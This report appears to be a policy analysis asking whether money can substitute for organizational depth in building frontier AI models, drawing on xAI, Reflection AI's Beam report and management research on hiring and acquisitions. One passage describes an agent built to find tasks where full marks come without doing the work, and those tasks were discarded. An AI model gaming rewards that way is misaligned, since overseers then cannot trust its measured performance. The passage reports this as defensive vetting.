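# Whether capital can substitute for organizational depth in building frontier AI

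## The question, and what it takes to build a frontier model

In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days and filled it with one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world. According to Ehsan's *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026), the New York Times reported in November 2026 that Musk had told staff the company was falling behind.

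A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best in existence at the time. Few firms make them, and most of those firms spent years developing the ability to do so. But chips and buildings can be bought and skilled people can be hired, so a very rich person or company might hope to get there faster by spending more. Whether that is possible affects how many actors could build such systems and how much warning everyone else would get.

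Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers, and it released its chatbot, Grok, that November. It merged with the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026 and renamed it twice, to SpaceXAI in July and to SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in October. This report calls the company xAI throughout.

### How a frontier model is made

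Another newcomer, Reflection AI, released its first model, Beam, in 2026 and described in unusual detail how it was made in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. It is not a frontier model in the strict sense. The company claims that it is among the leading Western open-weight models, which is a lower bar. But Reflection AI went through broadly the same steps as larger laboratories do.

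The work starts with chips and electricity. Most large models train on GPUs, specialized chips that do many calculations at once, and a cluster is many GPUs networked to work on one job. Suppliers can deliver nearly all of this. Reflection used Nvidia's standard racks of 72 GPUs, and its main training run used 6,144 GPUs. But the racks did not come with a way of running them, so Reflection wrote its own scheduler, the program that decides which job gets which machines. It also learned to use only 64 of the GPUs in each rack for the main job and keep the other eight on minor work, so that they could take over when something failed.

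Money can also buy some of the data. Reflection began with 245 billion web pages, some from commercial providers and some from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. After engineers removed exact copies, the English and technical documents held about 111 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and further filtering cut that to under 10 trillion. The choice of filter mattered, because standard published filters would have thrown out 80 to 88 percent of the technical web text that Reflection ended up using. The company also trained its own classifier to score pages for quality. With a popular free classifier instead, test models would have needed 1.35 times as much computing to do equally well on general web text.

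Nobody can afford to try every idea at full size, so laboratories settle the design with small experiments. Reflection tested each proposed change on a "ladder" of models, from about 300 million active parameters (the internal numbers that a model uses for any one token) up to 6 billion, before it committed to 23 billion. Engineers first fitted a curve to the unchanged design:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the model's prediction error, C is the computing used for training, and a, b and c are constants that come from the test results. Because b is negative, error falls toward the floor c as computing grows. A changed design's compute efficiency is the amount of computing the old design would have needed to reach the same error, divided by the amount the new one used. A score of 1.1 means the old design would have needed 10 percent more computing. Reflection attributed differences of 5 percent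 or less to noise.

One such test, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, costs roughly $100,000 in computing, according to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study that trained 64 models to compare designs. A rich newcomer can pay for hundreds of these runs, but it cannot simply buy the knowledge of which results to trust. The same study warns that at smaller sizes the differences between designs can nearly disappear once each model is carefully tuned. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) addresses a related problem, that small experiments for choosing the mix of training data may give results that don't hold at full scale. Reflection had to work around this problem too. Its full run would show the model some documents several times, while a small run would have shown them only once, so engineers shrank the data for the small runs in proportion.

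Experiments and other research take up most of the computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to synthetic data, models that were never released, and trial runs, which Epoch notes engineers often call "derisking runs". A newcomer that budgets only for the final run will therefore need between four and ten times that amount, unless it can use what others have learned. A follower may be able to skip some of the exploring by reading the leaders' papers or by training its model on the outputs of theirs, which is known as distillation. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this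 explanation but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

The main training run comes next. It is one continuous computation that sets the model's internal numbers from the data. Beam's took 21.9 days, and the job had to recover from interruptions 103 times. A typical restart took about an hour, much of it spent getting back to full speed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before it got there. Over the whole run, 77 percent of the elapsed time went into useful training. Engineers relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps with all the repairs they had collected, and the share rose from 73 to 92 percent. Reflection found the repairs in under three weeks, which may be encouraging for newcomers, but a laboratory that had already done such a run would presumably have started with them.

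After the main run, a model is good at continuing text, but it cannot yet work through long problems and does not reliably decline dangerous requests. Later training teaches it to do both. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Beam made over 100 million attempts in about four weeks, on about 10,500 GPUs, more than the main run had used. Laboratories can buy such tasks, and Reflection did, but bought tasks need checking. For tasks that involve operating a computer, Reflection built an agent to look for ways to get full marks without doing the work, and discarded every task on which the agent succeeded. A laboratory must also decide how to balance refusing harmful requests against complying with harmless ones, and no vendor can make that decision for it. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful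 requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

The outline of all this is perhaps no longer much of a secret. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared ten technical reports on leading image-generation models and found the same four training stages in all of them. It concluded that a laboratory joining the frontier in 2026 no longer has to discover a recipe, only to carry out the shared one well. If language models are similar, newcomers have less to find out than they once did. But Beam's 103 interruptions suggest that carrying out a known recipe is still a lot of work.

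Testing is easier to hire out. Reflection ran its own tests and had the security firms Gray Swan and Irregular probe Beam before release. But Reflection interpreted the results itself, and rated the model's risk as limited in all four categories it considered. Serving users takes more GPUs, which a developer can rent from cloud companies. The number depends on design decisions made at the start. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token, and Reflection estimates that it needs a quarter to a third of the computing that many comparable models need to run.

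### What organizational depth consists of

Organizational depth is what a laboratory has beyond money, machines and individual talent. A newcomer might be able to buy some parts of it but not others.

One part of organizational depth is having teams that are used to working together. A company can hire an experienced researcher in weeks, but a training run that runs day and night for three weeks also needs people who know whom to call and how to hand over a half-diagnosed fault. Reflection set up on-call rotas and structured handovers for this purpose. For outsiders, the best available sign of such teams is who stays and who leaves. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026), Musk said in March 2026 that he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up", which suggests that he too thought the company lacked something other than chips.

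In-house tools are another part, and probably the easiest to copy. Reflection's training software began as Megatron-LM, an existing framework, and much of the rest of its stack is open source, but the company still had to fit the pieces together. Swapping one ready-made routine for another cut the time per training step by 10 percent, and a fault in a free component was one reason the engineers chose a different internal layout for the model. One rough measure of a laboratory's tools is model FLOP utilization, the share of a cluster's theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into useful model computation. Beam's main run reached 21 percent when running steadily.

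Laboratories also keep records of what they have tried, including what failed. Published papers mostly describe successes, so a newcomer may repeat experiments that others abandoned years ago. Reflection's report describes a few of the company's dead ends, such as its finding that models with fewer than half a billion active parameters gave little useful signal. The company also kept a shared logbook of failures during its long runs. Researchers who change employers take some of this knowledge with them, but outsiders see almost none of it.

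The last part is judgement about what to try next, which matters most where experiments can't settle the question. Reflection sorted its English web text into twenty tiers by quality and tested how many of the best tiers to keep. The smallest test models did best with the top three, and the largest with the top six. The full run would be far bigger than any of these tests, so the team had to guess how far the trend would continue, and kept nine. It is hard to see how a company could buy that judgement except by hiring people who have made similar guesses before and seen how they turned out.

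### Four goals that people run together

"Catching up in AI" can mean building a large cluster, matching the frontier once, staying at the frontier, or doing any of these without being noticed. Money may be enough for some of these goals but not others.

Of these, a large cluster is the closest to something a company can simply buy. If a newcomer had a working cluster on the scale of the established laboratories' within a year or two, that would be evidence for substitution. Long delays that extra spending could not shorten, or chips that arrived and then sat idle, would be evidence against it. A company can have a large cluster without leading in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists five laboratories at the frontier of compute in late 2025 and ranks xAI as probably fifth. This makes xAI's record harder to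 interpret, because a company in fifth place may lag partly for lack of compute and not only for lack of depth. Compute alone does not determine how the models rank, either. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, and by November 2026 Musk was telling staff that both were ahead of xAI, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story.

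A newcomer would show that it had matched the frontier once by producing a model that scores as well as the best of its day on tests the newcomer did not choose. If well-funded newcomers with comparable compute kept falling short, that would count against substitution. A success is harder to interpret if the newcomer caught up through distillation, which means training on a rival's outputs. It would show that money can get a company close to the frontier, but the rival's organizational depth would have gone into the model it learned from.

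Staying at the frontier is harder than reaching it, because the frontier moves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what models can do, with no fixed threshold for size or training compute, and notes that the boundary shifts as technology progresses. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, estimates that changes in design and in training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2. A competitor that missed improvements of that size would have to buy about 2.5 times as much compute to keep pace, and do so again for the next generation. The useful measure is therefore a developer's lag behind the frontier, in months, over several releases. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), for instance, measured one gap behind the best closed models at about four months, or roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the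 lag stayed small while staff came and went, that would be strong evidence that capital can substitute for organizational depth. If it widened despite heavy spending, that would be evidence against substitution, though weaker than it looks, because poor management or a change of business plan could produce the same pattern. Comparing the developer with other newcomers helps to distinguish these explanations.

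Whether a newcomer can build a frontier model is a separate question from whether it can do so unnoticed. An effort counts as noticed if outsiders could have known about it, and roughly how large it was, before a model came out. Because buildings, power equipment and chip orders tend to leave traces, while a team's logbook and judgement do not, outsiders may be able to estimate what a newcomer has spent long before they can tell whether the effort is working.

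## Theories of why more money can or cannot build an organization faster

Economists and management scholars have argued for decades about whether a firm can use money to skip years of growth. Most of the best-known texts long predate large AI models, and their examples include chemical companies, photocopiers and atomic bombs. But they deal with a problem that a newcomer in AI also faces, which is what happens when someone tries to build in two years what others built in ten.

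### Limits on how fast people can join

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose treated a firm as a collection of resources, including what its employees had learned. According to Langlois's *Edith Penrose* (2024), a firm therefore loses capital when knowledgeable workers leave.

*50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* (Mahoney, 2009) summarizes Penrose's argument about how fast a firm can grow. A firm cannot hire managers who already have experience of that firm and of each other, because they get that experience only by working there. Existing managers also have to choose and instruct the recruits, which takes time away from their other work. The number of people who already know the firm therefore limits how many more it can usefully take in at once, and a firm that exceeds the limit becomes less efficient. Economists call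 this the Penrose effect.

Suppose each experienced person can train one recruit a year, and a recruit needs a year to become experienced. A founding group of twelve, the size of xAI's, would then have 24 experienced people after one year and 96 after three, whatever salaries it offered. The real training rate surely varies with the work.

Kor and Mahoney (2004) describe the bottleneck as top managerial and technical talent, which fits an AI laboratory better than a description limited to managers. The argument applies best to steps that require many people to coordinate closely, such as keeping a three-week training run going or dividing scarce compute among competing experiments. It applies less well to construction, because a building contractor arrives with managers and crews who have already worked together. The argument may also have less evidence behind it than its fame suggests, since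 *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (2018) describes the Penrose effect as a relatively less investigated part of the theory.

A similar problem arises within a single project. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) objected to measuring software work in man-months because the unit implies that people and time are interchangeable. They are interchangeable in picking cotton, where workers don't need to talk to each other, but not in debugging, where each step depends on the one before. In many projects, people can divide the work but have to coordinate. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

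In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do twelve man-months of work. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. Nine man-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. But one of the original three spends the next month training them, so only two man-months of work get done. With one month left, five trained people face seven man-months of work, plus the extra work of dividing the job five ways. Brooks reckons the project is just as late as if the manager had added nobody.

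Under Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks himself called this an outrageous oversimplification, and it doesn't cover firms that hire before they start. In building a model, many workers can easily share the job of checking purchased data, and small experiments can run in parallel. Working out why a training run has gone wrong is harder to divide, and the second half of a run can't be done before the first, even if AI agents supply the labour.

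### Know-how that builds up over time

Some things a firm needs have no market. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), Dierickx and Cool pointed out that a company can buy a specific technology but has to build up its ability to do research. They compared a firm's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Research spending flows in through the tap, and know-how leaks out as it becomes obsolete. A firm can increase its research spending at once, but its know-how takes time to accumulate.

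Dierickx and Cool used the term "time compression diseconomies" for the extra cost, or poorer result, of doing in one year what a firm would otherwise build up over several. They suggested that MBA students may learn less in a one-year program than in a two-year one, even with twice as much of everything except time. Similarly, a firm that doubles its research spending for half as long ends up knowing less than if it had spent at the original rate for the full period. Dierickx and Cool cited studies from the 1960s as evidence that this happens in research.

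*The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* derives the effect from diminishing returns to effort. Suppose a year's gain in know-how is the square root of the year's spending. A firm that spends 1 unit a year for two years gains 2, but a firm that spends both units in one year gains only 1.4. To gain 2 in one year, it has to spend 4 units, twice what the slower firm spends. On these assumptions, hurrying is expensive but possible, and a very rich newcomer might accept paying double. Jay Barney, whose theory Dierickx and Cool were criticizing, made a related argument in his reply, *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1989). He argued that even an asset that takes years to accumulate has a cost, which one can compare with the value of what the firm does with it.

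Extra money may stop helping where work comes in cycles. Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, list cycle time and limits on absorption among the factors that affect the cost of hurrying. A laboratory presumably learns some lessons only after training a large model and seeing how people use it, and it can apply them only to the next model. A newcomer that can pay for many small experiments at once must still train successive generations of models in sequence if each is to build on the last.

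Dierickx and Cool described other advantages for established firms. Firms that already know a lot often learn more easily. Firms in close touch with their customers hear more suggestions for new products, so a developer whose chatbot has few users may find research harder. Even a successful firm may not know which of its habits made it successful, which leaves rivals unsure what to copy.

But newcomers can catch up faster when know-how becomes obsolete quickly. Suppose that a newcomer starts from nothing and matches the yearly research spending of a leader whose stock of know-how has levelled off. After four years, the newcomer will have 34 percent as much know-how as the leader if a tenth of all know-how becomes obsolete each year, and 94 percent if half does. AI know-how probably becomes obsolete quickly, judging by the efficiency gain between Moonshot AI's K2 and K3 models. The calculation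 leaves out the leader's advantage in learning, though, which Dierickx and Cool thought could keep a firm ahead even when its know-how ages quickly.

### Learning from what others know

A newcomer can learn from others instead of discovering everything itself. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it, and argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They draw partly on evidence from psychology that students who had already learned Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than beginners did.

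A firm's absorptive capacity depends on how well its employees share knowledge, as well as on what each of them knows. An expert who reads every new paper is of little use if colleagues can't follow the explanation, and people also need to know who can help with what. A firm can try to buy the capacity by hiring staff, paying consultants or acquiring companies. Cohen and Levinthal expected this to have limited effect where the new knowledge had to fit in with the firm's other work, because outsiders don't know its needs and procedures. They cited a study that found considerable delays in integrating new technical staff. They called the extreme case "lockout", in which a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and can then no longer tell which developments matter.

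In model-building, this account fits the work of reading a rival's technical report and deciding which of its methods are worth testing. It fits less well when someone else has already put the knowledge into a usable form. Cohen and Levinthal allowed that if a firm can use outside knowledge without special expertise, its own research doesn't improve its ability to absorb that knowledge. Downloading and running an open-weight model comes close to this case, although improving the model does not. Cohen and Levinthal also saw that depth can close a firm off from outside ideas. Research they cite found that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer they have been together, and a firm with its own private language may reject good ideas from elsewhere. A newcomer has had less time to develop these habits.

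The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for instance, could not explain how they do it. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) reprints a 1995 study he wrote with Graham Spinardi on how far the design of nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national programs. Interviewees told them that a new designer needs about five years to become useful, even with a background in the right physics. One designer had tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook and failed.

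The early planners of the Los Alamos laboratory greatly underestimated the size of the job. Their first plans, in 1942, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Copying the work also took years. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the American bomb design and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain could call on more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos but took five years, partly because other organizations within the British state were slow to release skilled staff. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed but was short of skilled people, and it had not built a bomb by 1991.

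Perhaps the closest parallel to a newcomer in AI is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. It had access to the written records of Los Alamos, but only a small minority of its staff had designed weapons before, and the two laboratories got on badly. Livermore had no successful test until 1955, partly because it had chosen not to copy what Los Alamos had done.

MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that this evidence is limited. The national programs also had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken, and the programs differed in urgency and resources. The comparison with AI is loose because AI researchers publish a great deal and can test their work far more often than weapons designers can. It seems most apt for steps that depend on experience, such as diagnosing a failing training run or deciding how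 much data to discard.

### Why money might be enough

No firm does everything itself. Langlois describes the work of George Richardson, an economist who built on Penrose's ideas but paid more attention to cooperation between firms. Making a rifle, for example, takes woodworking for the stock and metalworking for the barrel, but one firm doesn't need both skills. Two firms can agree on their plans in advance, or they can trade. If a newcomer in AI can divide its work in the same way, it needs depth only in the parts it keeps.

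Buying a part should work best when the buyer can specify it in advance and check it on delivery. Chips, buildings, power equipment and rented computers for serving users meet both conditions fairly well. Tasks for reinforcement learning meet them only partly, since Reflection AI had to check the ones it bought. Choosing training data is even harder to outsource, because nobody can be sure that a mixture is right until the full-size model is finished. The newcomer also has to make the parts work together itself.

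Published methods reduce what a newcomer has to find out, as the shared recipe for image-generation models suggests. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, which itself helps. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that later nuclear programs could concentrate on one approach, whereas the Americans had pursued several at once. Three of the four countries that followed the United States in moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans had. Open models help more than papers because a newcomer can study how one works or build on it.

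Hired people bring know-how that no document contains. When the physicists at Los Alamos struggled with a less familiar area of physics, Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British specialist, provided much of the insight they needed. Most later nuclear programs could not recruit people from earlier ones. AI laboratories constantly recruit from each other, so the nuclear record probably overstates how hard it is to catch up in AI, although much depends on how well people perform after changing employers.

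Whether money can build an organization faster also depends on where a laboratory's know-how resides. Langlois describes Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's view that an organization's skills lie in its routines, which exist independently of the people who follow them. A car plant keeps running, and even keeps learning, as workers come and go. If AI laboratories are like car plants, a newcomer could lose its founders without much harm, but it would also gain little by hiring another laboratory's founders. If the know-how is mostly in people's heads, a newcomer can acquire it by hiring but has to worry about losing it when those people leave.

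A newcomer may also not need some kinds of know-how. Dierickx and Cool give the example of Canon, which wanted to compete with Xerox in photocopiers but had no comparable service network. Canon designed machines that needed less service, and Xerox's network lost much of its value. Similarly, an established AI laboratory's experience might lose much of its value if someone finds a simpler training method or has enough extra compute to make careful tuning unnecessary.

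### A formula for the disagreement

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how far one input can replace another:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)D^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output (which could mean how capable a model is), K is capital and D is organizational depth. The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital. The exponent r, which is at most 1, determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra capital makes up for a lack of depth.

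With a = 0.5 and depth (D) fixed at 1, raising capital (K) from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 5.5 if the two are perfect substitutes (r = 1), because output is then their average. As r approaches 0, the elasticity of substitution approaches 1 and output approaches the square root of K × D, or about 3.2 when K is 10. With an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1), output is 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/D), or about 1.8 for the same K.

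| Capital, with depth held at 1 | Output if perfect substitutes | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |

In the last column, no amount of capital raises output above 2. With capital at 10, doubling depth would raise output to 3.3, more than unlimited capital could achieve at the original depth. If the frontier were at 3, a newcomer with a depth of 1 could never reach it by buying more chips. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and depth has no natural unit.

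The formula holds depth fixed, and much of the disagreement is about whether it stays fixed. Money might substitute for depth, as when a laboratory runs so many experiments that it needs less judgement to choose a design. Or money might buy depth itself, through hiring or acquisitions. Penrose, like Dierickx and Cool, was mainly concerned with how fast a firm can add depth. If they were wrong about that, a newcomer could catch up even with a low elasticity of substitution. The elasticity probably also differs between steps, and is higher for building a data center than for choosing training data. A model needs every step, so the step where money helps least may limit the whole project.

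### What each theory predicts for a rich newcomer

None of these theories includes dates, so the periods below are judgement calls. The predictions are for a newcomer that has about as much compute as the leading laboratories and does not rely on distillation.

| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose effect | Very fast hiring makes the newcomer less productive for a year or more, and losing its most experienced people sets it back further. | It multiplies its staff or loses its founders, and its models keep gaining on the frontier. |
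| Time compression diseconomies | A crash program produces weaker models than an older laboratory's slower program of the same total cost. | The same total spending produces equally good models in half the time. |
| Absorptive capacity | The newcomer copies established methods well but falls behind when rivals move to new ones. | It takes up new methods as quickly as established laboratories do. |
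| Brooks's law | A model that is running late stays late after more people join the project. | New hires get a late model back on schedule. |
| Tacit knowledge | A team with nobody who has built a frontier model takes about as long as the pioneers did, even with good papers to read. | Such a team reaches the frontier much sooner. |
| Substitution | The newcomer reaches the frontier within two or three years and stays within a few months of it, even if many of its staff leave. | Several such newcomers fall further behind with each release. |

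## What studies of hired experts and acquired teams found

The more that experts' performance depended on their old employer's tools, colleagues and routines, the less a newcomer gains by hiring them. Researchers have measured this dependence for stock analysts, surgeons, engineers and the staff of startups. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI researchers' output after they move between frontier laboratories, so most of the evidence here comes from other kinds of work.

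### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing people's work before and after they change jobs can make the move seem to hurt their performance when it didn't, because firms tend to hire people who have just done very well, and some of that success is luck. Suppose that skill and luck account equally for the differences in people's results. Someone who scores 20 points above average this year will then score only about 10 points above average next year, even without changing jobs.

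The bias can also run the other way, making moves look more beneficial than they are. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) tracked professors who changed universities. After moving, they published 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year than in the baseline period, but their output had begun to rise before they moved. Compared with similar professors who had stayed or not yet moved, the effect of moving was close to zero. *Markets for Inventors* found that the quality of IBM inventors' work was one factor in who moved. People who change jobs are therefore not a random sample, and they may be either improving or past their peak.

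Firms that hire stars also tend to differ from those that don't. Some hire stars because they are already in trouble, and they might have done badly whomever they hired. According to Legal Futures' *Hiring elite lawyers only works for law firms "with other stars"*, Daniel Muzio and colleagues found that star lawyers could not rescue a law firm's declining group and sometimes made things worse. A good study therefore needs to compare both the people and the firms with similar ones that did not make the same choice.

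### Star analysts who changed banks

Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks in the United States from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual survey of the banks' clients ranked them among the best in the industry they covered. Analysts should find it easy to change employers, because most worked in the New York area and a new job rarely changed the industry they covered or the clients they served. Of the people Groysberg and colleagues interviewed on Wall Street, 85 percent thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

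In the year after changing banks, 46 percent of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later. Groysberg and colleagues concluded that firms cannot gain an advantage by hiring stars. That may be too strong, because a star who loses 20 percent is still valuable. If the work of several stars added up, a bank could offset the loss by hiring a quarter more of them. A very rich newcomer might be willing to pay for that, although Brooks's argument about coordination gives reason to doubt that the work would add up.

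*Can They Take It With Them?*, a paper on star analysts, reports that the size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of move.

| Kind of move | What happened to the analyst's performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker capabilities | One of the two largest declines |
| To a bank with similar capabilities | A decline that lasted two years |
| To a bank with better capabilities | No significant decline |
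| Alone | One of the two largest declines |
| With colleagues | No significant decline |

These differences are better evidence than the average drop, because analysts who were merely past their peak should have declined wherever they went and whoever came with them. But nobody assigned analysts to banks at random. A strong bank can pick analysts who are still improving, and an analyst whose colleagues are willing to follow may be unusually good to work with. The rankings depend on responsiveness and service as well as stock picks, so part of the decline may mean only that the new bank served its clients less well.

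Moving as a group does not guarantee success either. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people with him to County NatWest Securities. Most of the stars among them had left within two years, and County NatWest gave up its plan to become a major Wall Street firm.

The purpose of the hire matters too. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* found that analysts who joined a firm to strengthen an existing activity performed worse only briefly, while those who joined to start a new one suffered a lasting decline, though a smaller one if colleagues came with them. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, since almost everything they hire people to do is new to the firm. In 1987, Prudential Securities tried to join the top investment banks by hiring 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts in five months. By the following year it had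 stopped recruiting analysts and had fired a quarter of the stars it had hired.

Research by Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato, summarized by the Spanish business school IESE, found that hiring a star analyst did not on balance help the existing analysts. Those with lower status could lose resources and do worse. Investors also seem to have been sceptical. Groysberg and colleagues found that a bank's share price fell by an average of 0.74 percent when it announced a star hire, a loss of about $24 million. But banks usually hired stars when their shares were already lagging, and investors may have taken the announcement as a sign of more expensive hiring to come. The fall reflects investors' expectations, which may have been wrong.

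A popular summary of this research, CBS News' *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, makes the case against hiring stars look stronger than it is. It states that only 30 percent of a star's performance comes from the individual, but that figure comes from a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers, not from the research on analysts.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, avoided much of the selection problem by studying heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom operated at more than one hospital in the same few months. A surgeon is the same person at each hospital, with the same training and at the same point in a career, but each hospital supplies its own nurses, technicians and equipment. If practice is fully portable, an operation at one hospital should prepare a surgeon equally well for the next operation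 at either.

The 2003 version of the paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons worked at two or more hospitals. Huckman and Pisano looked at whether patients died in hospital, adjusting for how ill they were beforehand. The average risk of death was 1.8 percent. When a surgeon had done about 18 more operations at a hospital in the previous quarter, a typical patient's risk of dying there was 0.34 percentage points lower. Extra operations at other hospitals made almost no difference.

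Good surgeons may attract more patients, which would produce a similar pattern, so Huckman and Pisano measured practice by the previous quarter's operations and controlled for each surgeon's and hospital's earlier death rates. They also considered whether busy surgeons get the best nurses. When they controlled for a surgeon's share of all the bypass operations at a hospital, the difference between practice at that hospital and practice elsewhere was significant only at the 13 percent level, so the surgeon's influence there may explain part of the difference. The estimate for practice elsewhere is also too imprecise to rule out a fairly large benefit.

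Splitting operations between hospitals has a moderate effect. Huckman and Pisano calculated that if an average surgeon who split operations 60–40 between two hospitals moved them all to the main one, the death rate would fall from 3.00 to 2.68 percent. That would move the surgeon from the 50th percentile of death rates to the 43rd. Surgeons kept their general skill when they changed hospitals, but the benefit of recent practice with a particular team and its equipment didn't transfer.

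### What a firm learns from the people it hires

A hired expert may perform worse than before and still teach the new employer a great deal. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so they show whose ideas an engineer used after moving. These engineers built on their former employers' ideas more often than new colleagues who had never worked there.

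Song and colleagues also found that this transfer was more likely when the hiring firm was less committed to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core areas. All three conditions seem to favor newcomers, which have little past technology. The second is a little surprising, because the theory of absorptive capacity suggests the opposite. Perhaps a hired engineer can supply some of the background the firm lacks.

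Song and colleagues measured whether ideas moved with the people hired, so their result is compatible with the finding that star analysts did worst when banks hired them to start something new. The analyst studies measured how well the person performed. A new laboratory might get less out of a researcher than the old one did and still learn in a week something that would have taken months to discover.

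A patent citation shows that somebody used an idea, but not that the firm became better at its work. Firms also choose engineers partly for what they know, so comparing hired engineers with their new colleagues cannot show whether the firm would have picked up the same ideas another way.

### Employees who arrive through an acquisition

If experts do better when they move with colleagues, a rich firm could buy whole teams by acquiring startups, without having to work out which members were responsible for a team's success. But acquired employees are hard to keep. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census records to study about 3,700 acquisitions of young high-tech firms between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared 230,000 acquired employees with regular hires who joined the same acquirers in the same year, matching the groups on earnings, age and gender. In the first year after the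 acquisition, 34 percent of the acquired employees left, compared with 12 percent of the regular hires. The gap narrowed in later years.

Kim argues that acquired employees leave more often than ordinary hires because they didn't choose their new employer. Founders usually have a say, so Kim left them out of the main analysis. To test the explanation, Kim scored each firm by how often its former employees had gone on to join other startups. Acquired employees whose old firm scored higher than the acquirer were roughly 50 percent more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired employees. Ordinary hires who moved to a lower-scoring firm were no more likely to leave than other ordinary hires. Departures were also more common among high earners, presumably the people the acquirer most wanted to keep.

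The records do not show whether people quit or lost their jobs. Kim tried to reduce this problem by counting only employees who worked for the acquirer for at least two quarters, and found no major difference between the two groups in how often leavers became unemployed. The study measures retention, not output, and an acquirer that needed a team for one urgent project might not mind if a third of the team left a year later. Some acquirers may not want the output at all. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), a theoretical paper, shows that a firm can have reason to buy a startup just to keep its staff from a competitor.

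The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), found that the gap was smaller when employees had been at the startup a long time, when the founders stayed together, or when the acquirer ran the startup as a separate unit. This fits the evidence on analysts, because in each case more of the original working relationships probably survived. But a team kept separate has fewer chances to pass on what it knows to the rest of the firm, which may have been the reason for buying it.

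### Studies of AI workers

Two recent studies cover AI workers, but mostly at companies that use AI and don't build frontier models. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tracked job moves between more than 16,000 American firms from 2010 to 2023. They found that firms became more productive when they hired AI workers from companies that had invested heavily in AI. After allowing for the size of the workforce, the gains were two to three times as large as those from hiring other information technology workers. But the gains came mainly from hiring people who had worked at companies that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly, and hiring from other companies brought little benefit.

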